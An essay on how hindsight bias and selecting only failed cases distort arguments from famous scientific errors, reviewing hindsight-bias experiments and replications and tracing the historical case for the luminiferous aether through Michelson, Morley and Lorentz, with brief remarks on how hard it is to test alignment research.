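# Hindsight bias and case selection in drawing lessons from failed scientific theories

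## How famous errors are used to judge experts

Scientific communities have sometimes accepted theories that turned out to be false. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. Geologists held for decades that the continents do not move, and doctors taught that stress causes stomach ulcers. People often cite such cases to argue that experts are poor judges of theory and that outsiders should put less trust in what experts believe today.

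The argument was already familiar in Paris in the 1890s, where it contributed to a public quarrel over the "bankruptcy of science", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. In 1889 the critic Ferdinand Brunetière wondered whether natural selection might soon be forgotten, as Descartes's vortices had been. In 1893 Tolstoy argued that, unless his century was an exception, later generations would see some of its science much as his contemporaries saw medieval scholasticism.

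The novelist Michael Crichton gave a modern version of this argument in a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003). He said that "the track record of the consensus is nothing to be proud of", citing childbed fever, pellagra (a disease of poor diet that doctors took for an infection) and continental drift, and then attacked the official findings on second-hand smoke and the climate. The lecture circulated widely and its arguments often turn up in critiques of climate science, according to Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*. Mind Matters (2025), a commentary site, was still quoting the passage on consensus. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cited the aether in an argument about AI safety research.

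Without its examples, the argument has three steps:

1. Experts once accepted theory X, and they were confident of it.
2. X was wrong.
3. So the confidence of experts in an untested theory is weak evidence that the theory is true.

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) calls the argument from famous errors a "simple argument" that people who spread doubt about science often use, and he sets out to rebut it. Historians can check its first two steps, but the third generalises from them to theories that are still open, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in that step. Crichton distrusted consensus as such, so he did not limit his version to untested theories. A version with that limit is harder to dismiss. In most sciences, observations eventually refute a bad theory, and the worry is how far experts' confidence can be trusted before then.

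### The terms

A failed theory is one that a scientific community accepted and later abandoned as false. This definition excludes the mistakes of single scientists and popular beliefs that scientists never shared, which rules out more of the well-known examples than one might expect. In *Thaler's Question* (2010), the economist Richard Thaler asked scientists and writers on the website Edge for their favourite wrong scientific belief and offered the flat earth as a model. Two respondents, Charles Simonyi and Gregory Cochran, objected that educated people have known the earth's shape since antiquity. Another favourite is Lord Kelvin's supposed announcement in 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover, which he never made, according to the popular science site OpenMind.

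A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the people who work on a question. The threshold for broad agreement is a matter of choice, and Crichton never specified one. *When is a Fact a Fact?*, a published conversation between Bacevic and Vickers, discusses a scale on which about 80% agreement counts as weak and 90% or 95% as strong. Vickers also wants the community to be large, international and diverse. He reasons that scientists differ in politics, temperament and appetite for risk, so it takes a great deal of evidence to bring nearly all of them to the same view.

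A decisive test is an observation or experiment whose result leads nearly all experts to accept or drop a theory. In the late nineteenth century, some eminent scientists still regarded atoms as a useful fiction at best. Einstein later predicted how Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid, would behave if atoms existed, and the physicist Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed his predictions. After this decisive test, the leading sceptics accepted atoms one after another.

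Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of it allows ordinary experiments, but its most important claims concern systems more capable than any that now exist, and the decisive test of those claims is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but less informative. For alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) and see whether it causes a catastrophe, by which time it might be impossible to correct. So researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments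 on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how far that evidence applies to more capable ones.

Some of this work lacks even indirect experiments. People judge conceptual alignment research mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles it. In a talk at the AI developer Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave as examples research agendas, accounts of dangers that nobody could yet investigate, and the overall case that a system is safe. He thought that the human record of progress by "just thinking about it" looked worse than the record of experimental science. Conceptual work can become testable over time. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, Carlsmith noted, but it also made a prediction about the planet Mercury that astronomers could check. Engineers also routinely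 vouch for rockets and reactors in conditions they have never tried, because they understand the conditions they have tried well. People dispute how much of alignment research can be assured in this way.

### Four kinds of case

A community can accept a theory or reject it, and later science can find the theory right or wrong. That makes four kinds of case, here with letters for the number of theories of each kind:

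| | Later science found it right | Later science found it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The community accepted it** | A: continental drift, after the 1960s | B: stress as the cause of stomach ulcers |
| **The community rejected it** | C: continental drift, before the 1960s | D: cold fusion |

Doctors blamed ulcers on stress until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced them to a bacterium. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists dismissed him for half a century. Bacevic and Vickers recount that geologists changed their minds before satellites measured the continents moving. The same theory therefore counts as rejected or accepted by experts depending on the date chosen.

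Cold fusion is the claim, made by Pons and Fleischmann in 1989, that an electrochemical cell on a laboratory bench had given off more heat than conventional theory could explain. Several groups failed to reproduce the effect and most scientists dropped it, but the physicist Brian Josephson did not. In a 2004 talk at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he called cold fusion the modern equivalent of continental drift, which would move it from D to C. Placing it in D follows the majority of experts. This is a minor problem for the argument, because the columns of the table depend on the verdicts of later scientists, so we have to trust those scientists in order to distrust their predecessors.

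Collections of famous errors belong in cell B. Thaler's drew 65 contributors, and ulcers, fixed continents and the aether each came up more than once. Collections of wrongly rejected theories, including Josephson's talk and much of Crichton's list, belong in cell C. Crichton cites Alexander Gordon, who argued in 1795 that childbed fever was infectious, and says agreement took more than a century. The two kinds of collection overlap heavily. Geologists who rejected continental drift usually accepted fixed continents, so Crichton could list the episode as a rejected truth while the biologist Neil Shubin, answering Thaler, listed it as an accepted falsehood. Adding the two lists together counts such episodes twice.

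Few people have collected examples for cell A, accepted theories that held up, or cell D, rejected theories that deserved rejection. The chemist Irving Langmuir's lecture "Pathological Science" is unusual in being about D. It covered phenomena that some scientists had claimed to find but that were not real. For A, the physiologist Charles Richet answered Brunetière in 1895 with a catalogue of scientific successes. In one of his cases, two chemists had written in 1823 that almost certainly nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, and forty years later chemists had done so. Vickers offered a shorter list on OUPblog, which includes the facts that the Sun is a star and that dinosaurs once roamed the earth. The main reason for the shortage may be that these examples make dull reading. Accepted theories that hold up become lines in textbooks, while people soon forget rejected theories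 that deserved rejection.

The missing cells matter because the third step of the argument depends on all four. Experts' acceptance of a theory is good evidence for it to the extent that they accept true theories more often than false ones. They accept A/(A + C) of the true theories and B/(B + D) of the false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one history A is 90, B and C are 10 each, and D is 890. Experts then accept 90% of true theories and about 1% of false ones, so their acceptance is strong evidence. In another history, all four cells are 10. Experts then accept half of the true theories and half of the false ones, so their acceptance is no evidence at all. Both histories contain the same ten accepted errors and the same ten wrongly rejected truths, so a collection of famous mistakes would be the same for both.

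### Where the argument can fail

The argument can fail because people interpret the cases knowing the outcome, because they choose the cases for having failed, or because the cases may not resemble the present one.

People who read about a failed theory already know how it turned out, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Crichton complained that geologists took fifty years to acknowledge "what any schoolchild sees", the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America. Shubin made the same remark, but added that nobody could then imagine how continents would push through the ocean floor. The fit is striking to a reader who has heard of plate tectonics, but to a geologist in 1920 it was one suggestive fact about a process that seemed impossible. A related error, outcome bias, is judging a decision by how it turned out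 instead of by what the people deciding knew at the time.

This objection has limits. According to *Book Review* in Technology and Society, the historian Naomi Oreskes studied several cases in *Why Trust Science?* in which an apparent consensus went wrong, and argued that each had raised red flags that people could have seen at the time. If she is right, some of the experts judged badly by the standards of their own day. But we cannot learn from failures alone how often theories that held up raised the same red flags.

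Thaler asked for "wrong scientific beliefs that we've already learned were wrong". Choosing cases because they failed is called selection on the outcome, and it leaves no successes to compare them with. This does no harm in a collection of curiosities, but it is a problem if the aim is to find principles that make such mistakes more likely, as Thaler also hoped to do. The chemist Derek Lowe suggested to him that the "bad air" theory of disease lasted partly because it had no compelling rival. That may be true, but plenty of correct theories have also had no compelling rival, and a list of errors gives no way to tell whether the lack of one is a warning sign.

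Estimating an error rate from history also requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one, and the choice of class can decide the answer. If the class includes eighteenth-century medicine, the record looks poor. Vickers admits only claims that at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community would call a scientific fact, and maintains that none has ever been overturned. That is a striking claim, but he chose his criterion already knowing the historical record. The claim also offers little reassurance about a small, young field whose members disagree about basic questions, such as alignment research. Supporters of any rejected idea can also cite a past case that they think resembles theirs, as Josephson did when he argued from Wegener to cold fusion.

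### Three conclusions

How much a list of failed theories matters depends on what someone wants it to prove. The mildest conclusion is that experts can be wrong, and one real failed theory is enough to establish it, however that theory was chosen and however obvious its falsity looks now. Even this conclusion has practical uses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that alignment results stay provisional until they have survived deliberate attempts by other teams to break them, because a false sense of security could be catastrophic. That recommendation requires only that error is possible and the stakes are high, not that experts are bad judges in general.

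A stronger conclusion is that experts are often wrong. This is a claim about a base rate, the share of accepted theories that are wrong, or B/(A + B) in the table. Crichton said that the list of consensus errors "goes on and on", and it may, but the error rate could still be low if there are enough accepted theories. He gave no evidence in his lecture about how many there are.

The strongest conclusion is that these experts are probably wrong now on this question. It requires a reference class that includes the present question and in which experts were wrong more than half the time, and no other evidence about the question that would lower the estimate. Philosophers have a general argument like this, the pessimistic induction, which infers that present theories are probably false because many successful past ones were. Crichton attempts a similar argument in his lecture when he moves from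 childbed fever to second-hand smoke. He also had specific complaints about the second-hand smoke research, including that the US Environmental Protection Agency had relaxed its usual statistical threshold. If those complaints were sound, they would count against the finding without the example of Gordon's eighteenth-century patients, and if they were unsound, it is hard to see what that example could add.

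## Experiments on judging the past once the outcome is known

When Crichton said that any schoolchild sees the fit between Africa and South America, he already knew that the continents had moved. Psychologists can measure how much such knowledge changes a judgement by giving two groups the same facts, telling only one group what happened next, and comparing their answers.

### The Gurkha war

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), which a medical journal reprinted as a classic in 2003, founded this line of research. Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student in Jerusalem, had students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of its facts favored the British and others the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but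 they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes and asked students to estimate the probability of each from the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence, different for each group, that reported one of the outcomes as true. The British had won, so three of these groups read a false ending. The table gives the average answers, in per cent, for groups of 20 students.

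| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Whichever ending the students read, they thought it more probable than did students who had read none. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and with three more passages, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in psychotherapy. All 24 comparisons across the experiments showed a rise, which averaged 10.8 percentage points. The rise was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

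The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated, on a scale from one to seven, how important it was that the officers had learned caution after setbacks. Those who read that the British won rated it 5.78, those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11, and those given no ending rated it 4.28. Fischhoff compared this with the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear".

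None of this proves that anyone made a mistake, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas had won. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge would be right to raise the estimate above 50%, but wrong to believe that they would have given the higher figure without hearing the news.

His second experiment tested for that mistake. Fischhoff gave 80 more students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". In 13 of 16 comparisons they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than uninformed students had. The average rise was 9.2 percentage points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. The Gurkha war, which nearly every account of this research retells, showed the weakest effect. It produced two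 of the three exceptions, and students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from students who had not been told the outcome. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except chance variation in small groups.

In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending attributed too much foresight to the others in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to reading about a failed theory, because the reader also has to imagine what other people could see.

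Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied memory. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how probable various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. In their overview *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) note that these two designs, one about probabilities and one about memory, have dominated the field ever since. A modern reader of the aether's history is like a participant in the first kind of experiment. A geologist recalling what he thought of continental drift in 1955 is like a participant in the second, so scientists' memoirs should be read with care.

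### Judging the results of experiments

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied hindsight about scientific results instead of wars, which is closer to the case of failed theories. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe the study in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. All participants read how some experiments had been designed. One group then read the results, while the other considered the same results as possibilities. People who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment.

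The second of these answers, a forecast, matters most here. People who knew the results had become more confident about what a future experiment would find. Some of that increase was reasonable, since one experiment is some evidence about the next. But a reader who feels that a finding was inevitable forgets how open the question was for the people who ran the experiment. The participants judged single experiments, though, while the evidence about a theory like fixed continents built up over decades and pointed in several directions.

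Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated this study with 608 people and found the effect again, with a size of *d* = 0.40. This means the averages of the two groups differed by 0.40 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the result scored higher on the bias than about 66% of those who did not. The researchers also studied whether people show hindsight bias about the replicability of hindsight bias.

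Munnich and colleagues had less success with a similar design. They gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies, on subjects such as early television and language delay. Some participants did not know the result, some did, and some also read an explanation of it. The online workers who did not know the results were more surprised by all four, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one. Among the students, those who read explanations were, if anything, more surprised. Neither experiment showed a consistent effect on how likely people thought the results were to recur.

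Two features of the design may explain this. All participants had to explain how the study could have come out the other way before they gave their ratings, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. The groups were also small, with about 37 people each in the first experiment and 55 in the second. By my rough calculation, using the normal approximation for a two-group test on one description, the experiments would have missed a real effect of 0.40 about half the time.

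### Replications and the size of the effect

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues also repeated his second experiment, the one with the instruction to ignore the outcome, with 890 people. They found a clear bias (*d* = 0.60), according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a *d* of 0.12. Their abstract gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is so lopsided around 0.12 that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

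FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024, bringing the total to two failures and one success. That count probably overstates the case against Fischhoff. Pinto and Seda and colleagues both looked for a link with depressive symptoms and report their null results in almost the same words, so the two studies may not be independent. Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment, so its design can't explain why their results differ. The population, the translation or the choice of passages might, and the weak Gurkha result of 1975 suggests that the passage can matter a good deal.

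Two meta-analyses give steadier estimates by combining the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement. They called this small and thought the bias might be less worrying than psychologists assumed. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The two estimates are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when groups are of equal size.

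Both averages may be somewhat high, since journals have tended to prefer positive results and only 12 of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues used were unpublished. The size of the effect also varied a lot. Both teams found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the effect also depended on familiarity with the task. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of as few as 0% of people and at most 7% to 27%, depending on familiarity and on how people learned the outcome.

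### Why knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Fischhoff proposed that people fit the outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it. They look for a coherent story, so the facts that lead to the known ending become more prominent and the others fade. He also suggested that people may reason backwards from the outcome, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and never notices the wrong turns.

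If the bias comes from building a causal story, it should shrink when there is no story to build. Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie tested this in 1991 and found that people who learned that an outcome had come about by chance showed no hindsight bias. Explanations seem to strengthen the bias. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Wong in which people read either a real finding about teaching methods or its opposite. Both kinds of finding seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. This is a problem for anyone who learns about failed theories from textbooks or lectures, because those accounts nearly always explain why the theory was wrong.

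On another account, the bias is a by-product of learning. People who learn a fact update their knowledge of the whole subject, and then have only the updated knowledge to work from when they recall or reconstruct an earlier judgement. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) tested this with estimates of numerical values. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, a conceptual replication (a new test of the same idea by a somewhat different method). People misremembered their estimates after learning the true values of the objects they had judged, and also after learning only the values of other objects of the same sort. Their estimates of new objects improved at the same time.

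On this account, a reader who knows plate tectonics is reasonable to give the fit of the coastlines more weight, because it is better evidence to someone with that knowledge. But nobody can easily set that knowledge aside when judging a geologist who lacked it. The two accounts are compatible, and Blank, Musch and Pohl think that several processes produce the bias.

They also distinguish between seeing an outcome as inevitable and seeing it as foreseeable, and cite a study in which people saw a failed Olympic bid as inevitable but unforeseeable. Only foreseeability bears on how well experts judged. A reader can consistently hold that the aether theory was bound to fail, since light needs no medium, and that no physicist in 1870 could have known it.

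### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias can arise even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky operation. The raters knew the risk, but they rated the same decision higher when the patient survived than when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that the outcome influenced the ratings.

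The counterpart in science is to treat the acceptance of a theory as bad judgement because the theory turned out to be false. Suppose the evidence made a theory 90% likely and the experts accepted it. In one such case in ten the theory will be false, but the experts will have judged as well as in the other nine. A reader could avoid hindsight bias by recovering the 90% figure from the old journals, and still think less of the experts because the theory was false.

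### What reduces the effect

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, describes an example in his essay *Hindsight bias* (2007). Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge, whose blockage could cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew of the flood but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% found it negligent. Fischhoff also concludes that warnings do very little in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his review of the field, and Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects on average.

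Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias became smaller, though it did not disappear, when people who knew an experiment's result explained how it could have had the opposite one. More explanation is not always better. Munnich and colleagues report that in 2002 Sanna and colleagues asked people for either two or ten thoughts about an alternative outcome of the Gurkha war. Those who had to find two thought the alternative more likely, while those who had to find ten thought it less likely, apparently because they struggled to find ten and concluded that there was little to say for it. A reader of a failed theory would therefore do better to look for the two best reasons for believing it than to compile every reason anyone gave.

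Writing down a prediction before the result arrives leaves a record that memory cannot alter, but it may not change how expected the result seems afterwards. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. Some had preregistered their studies, fixing their questions and analysis before seeing the data. The correlation between preregistration and expectedness was −0.01, according to Rubin's newsletter post *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, which quotes the paper. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The poster presenters chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the result is weak evidence about whether preregistration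 reduces hindsight bias.

### What this means for readers of failed theories

The experiments suggest that readers of a failed theory are likely to overrate how visible its flaw was, and so to judge past experts too harshly. Fischhoff's third experiment supports this directly. Readers are also likely to believe that they would have seen the flaw themselves, as the students in his second experiment did on a smaller scale. This second error may do more damage, because a reader who makes it finishes studying the aether with more confidence in his own judgement of unsettled theories.

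Engineers had warning signs about the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that, to prevent the disaster, they would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. Accepted theories also have anomalies, most of which later turn out to be harmless. An anomaly that eventually led to a theory's rejection shows that experts judged badly only if it looked worse at the time than the ones they rightly ignored. One of Yudkowsky's commenters objected that organisations do sometimes miss dangers they could have caught, and that hindsight bias can become an excuse for every such failure. The objection is fair, and the laboratory results give some idea of how much hindsight bias can excuse.

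In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and multiplied them by 3.5 in the most extreme case. Suppose a reader thinks that a sensible expert would have given a theory a 90% chance of being false, or odds of nine to one. Dividing those odds by 2 and by 3.5 lowers the chance to 82% and 72%. Experts who were nearly certain that the theory was true would still look badly wrong. This correction can change the verdict in a close case, but not when experts ignored overwhelming evidence.

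Correcting for hindsight also gives experts only a partial defense. It shows that those who accepted a failed theory were less foolish than they look, but the third step of the argument from famous errors concerns whether experts' confidence is good evidence, and careful people can be confidently wrong. If the theory's flaw could not have been seen at the time, competence did not protect those experts from error, and it may not protect today's experts either. Hindsight bias does undermine the claim, often added to this argument, that outsiders would have done better.

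The implications for historians are less clear. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on their questionnaires and knew nothing about the events beyond a paragraph. A historian may spend years on one episode, reading letters and papers by people who did not know how it would end. Fischhoff suggested in 2025 that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias, and that is much of what a historian does. But historians also construct causal stories, and they know the ending when they begin. They call accounts that treat the past as progress towards present knowledge "Whig history", and Fischhoff took some of his early evidence from historians' complaints about one another. Experiments with short passages cannot settle which of these influences is stronger. They are a better guide to people who cite the aether in a lecture or an online argument, many of whom know about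 as little of its history as Fischhoff's students knew of the war in Nepal.

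## Reading a failed theory from the evidence of its time

Historians criticized hindsight long before psychologists measured it. The best-known criticism is Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1965), a reprint of a 1931 book. The Whigs were an English political party, and Whig historians told the history of England as the slow victory of Protestantism, Parliament and liberty over their opponents. Butterfield thought the mistake went well beyond party loyalty, and he called studying the past with one eye on the present "the source of all sins and sophistries in history".

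Butterfield's explanation is about selection. Every history leaves out most of what happened, but a Whig historian keeps only what resembles the present, which guarantees that the past will seem to lead neatly to it. This distorts the losing side most, because its members appear only as obstacles. Butterfield wanted historians to ask why people in the sixteenth century were so given to persecution, instead of whom we should thank for religious liberty. The equivalent for physics is to ask why able people were sure that light needs a medium.

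Historians of science took up the term much later. Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, traced its first use in their field to a conference exchange in 1961 and found it commonplace by the mid-1970s. By then they mostly used it against anachronistic vocabulary, such as talk of Aristotle's "biology". Butterfield had not been concerned with such vocabulary, and he did not doubt scientific progress.

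The science writer Philip Ball (2015), in *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, also accepts that science progresses, but he judges past theories in the context of their time. He considers a theory good if it accounts adequately for the observations without too many arbitrary assumptions, whether or not it later proves right. By that standard, Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was a good theory for centuries, while a theory of quanta from Newton would have been a bad one because he had no observations that required it.

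### What a contextual reading requires

Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1982) combined historians' advice with the results of his experiments. Since warnings barely reduce hindsight bias, he recommended going back to what people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as transcripts of the information that reached the Pearl Harbor command before the attack. He also described how Douglas Freeman tried to ignore later events while writing about each period of Robert E. Lee's life. Fischhoff admired this rule but pointed out that most people already know Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

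He also advised asking what problem people were trying to solve, because many apparent errors are skilful solutions to the wrong problem. For a failed theory, this means recovering the evidence scientists had, the rival theories they could have chosen, and the standards they used to choose.

The evidence has to include how each result looked when it was new. Fischhoff lists the "critical experiment", which settles a dispute at once, among the myths that hindsight produces, and quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's remark that such experiments are seen as crucial only decades later. Rival theories also matter, because scientists choose between the theories they have. A theory with serious faults may still be the best available, and an idea that nobody has worked out in detail is hardly a competitor. Standards change too. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that understanding a phenomenon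 meant describing a mechanism that could produce it, so a theory consisting only of equations would have seemed unfinished to them.

### The case for the aether

In 1800 physicists had two theories of light. According to the emission theory, which Newton had favoured, light is a stream of particles, while according to the wave theory it is a wave. Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel built up the case for waves over the next two decades, partly by showing that two beams of light can cancel each other. In 1818 Fresnel entered his theory for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, showed that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which the wave theory required and the emission theory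 ruled out.

Every other wave that physicists knew was a movement of something, such as water, air or a string. If light was a wave and reached us from the stars, space had to contain something that could vibrate. Michelson's 1881 paper *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* begins by stating that the wave theory assumes this.

Physicists then had to work out how the aether behaves when matter moves through it. Around 1810 Arago had tested whether a prism bends starlight differently when the earth moves towards a star and when it moves away, and had found no difference. Fresnel explained this in 1818 by proposing that a moving transparent body passes on only part of its speed to the light inside it. Light travels at speed *c* in empty space and at *c*/*n* in a body with refractive index *n*. If the body moves at speed *v* in the same direction as the light, Fresnel's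 formula for the speed of the light is

*c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²).

The expression in brackets is his drag coefficient. It is about 0.44 for water and almost zero for air.

In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau tested Fresnel's formula for how much moving water carries light along with it. He sent half of a beam of light with a stream of water and the other half against it, then combined them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the water had carried the light along completely, the pattern would have shifted by about 0.46 of a fringe. Fresnel's formula gave 0.20, and Fizeau measured 0.23.

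Fresnel also used the formula to predict that filling a telescope with water would not change how far it must be tilted to observe a star. Astronomers have to tilt their telescopes slightly because the earth moves while starlight travels down the tube, an effect called stellar aberration. Light is slower in water, which would seem to require a larger tilt, but in 1871 George Airy built a water-filled telescope and found that the tilt stayed the same.

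James Clerk Maxwell had meanwhile found support for the aether in a separate part of physics. In the 1860s he calculated how fast electric and magnetic disturbances should travel, using electrical measurements that did not involve light. His result agreed with the measured speed of light to within about 2%. He inferred that light is a disturbance in the same medium that carries electric and magnetic forces. In an encyclopaedia article of 1878 he wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets and the stars.

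The theory had known difficulties. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and among ordinary materials only solids carry such waves through their interior. The aether therefore had to be stiff but also let the planets through. George Stokes suggested that it might resemble pitch, which is rigid when struck but flows under slow pressure. Another difficulty was that Fresnel's coefficient required a body to drag a different amount of aether for each colour, because the refractive index differs slightly between colours.

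### The experiments of Michelson and Morley

If the earth moves through a stationary aether at its orbital speed of 30 km per second, the aether should stream past every laboratory like a wind. Albert Michelson designed an instrument to detect this wind. It splits a beam of light, sends the halves along two arms of length *L* at right angles, reflects them back, and recombines them to make interference fringes.

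Suppose one arm points into the wind. Light travels out at speed *c* − *v* and back at *c* + *v*, so the round trip takes about (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/*c*²). Light in the other arm has to travel slightly diagonally to keep up with the moving mirror, and takes about (2*L*/*c*)(1 + *v*²/2*c*²). Turning the instrument through a right angle swaps the arms, which should shift the fringes. But *v*²/*c*² is only one part in a hundred million, and Maxwell had thought the effect too small for any terrestrial experiment to detect.

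In 1881, in Germany, Michelson tried to detect the earth's motion through the aether. He saw no clear shift in the interference fringes and concluded that the aether was not at rest. But he had overlooked the effect of the aether wind on the beam travelling across it, so he expected a shift twice as large as the theory implied. The correct figure was about 0.04 of a fringe, not much larger than the experimental error, so a physicist in 1881 had good reason to be unconvinced by the result.

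Michelson and the chemist Edward Morley then repeated Fizeau's experiment more precisely and again confirmed Fresnel's coefficient, according to *Relativistic Velocity Addition* on the physics blog Galileo Unbound. In 1887 they tested again for the ether wind, using extra mirrors to lengthen the light's path to about 11 metres, which made the expected shift 0.4 of a fringe. The shift they saw was at most 1/40 of that, according to *The Michelson-Morley Experiment*, a short online summary. Because the shift is proportional to the square of the wind's speed, any wind had a speed of no more than about a sixth of the earth's orbital speed.

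*On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther* begins with competing explanations of aberration. Michelson and Morley were asking how the aether moves, and neither concluded from their null result that it did not exist. But no version of the aether theory now fitted every result. The null result counted against Fresnel's aether, which stays almost still as the earth passes through it. It agreed with the theory Stokes had proposed in 1845, in which the earth carries the nearby aether along with it. However, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had argued in 1886 that Stokes's explanation of aberration required the aether to flow in a way that was mathematically impossible for an ordinary incompressible fluid.

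### Why Lorentz kept the aether

Lorentz set out to repair Fresnel's version. In the theory he developed from 1892, the aether never moves, and matter contains charged particles that disturb it and respond to it. Moving water affects light because its charged particles move, so no aether has to be dragged and the difficulty about colours disappears. *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (Weinstein, 2025) describes how Lorentz derived Fresnel's coefficient from Maxwell's equations in 1895 using local time, a time variable that depends on position as well as on the clock. The theory also explained why all the experiments sensitive to effects of size *v*/*c* had failed to detect the earth's motion.

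The 1887 experiment was sensitive to effects of the much smaller order *v*²/*c*². To explain its result, Lorentz had to assume, as George FitzGerald had also proposed in 1889, that bodies moving through the aether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This would make the travel times in the two arms exactly equal, and would shorten the earth by about six centimetres.

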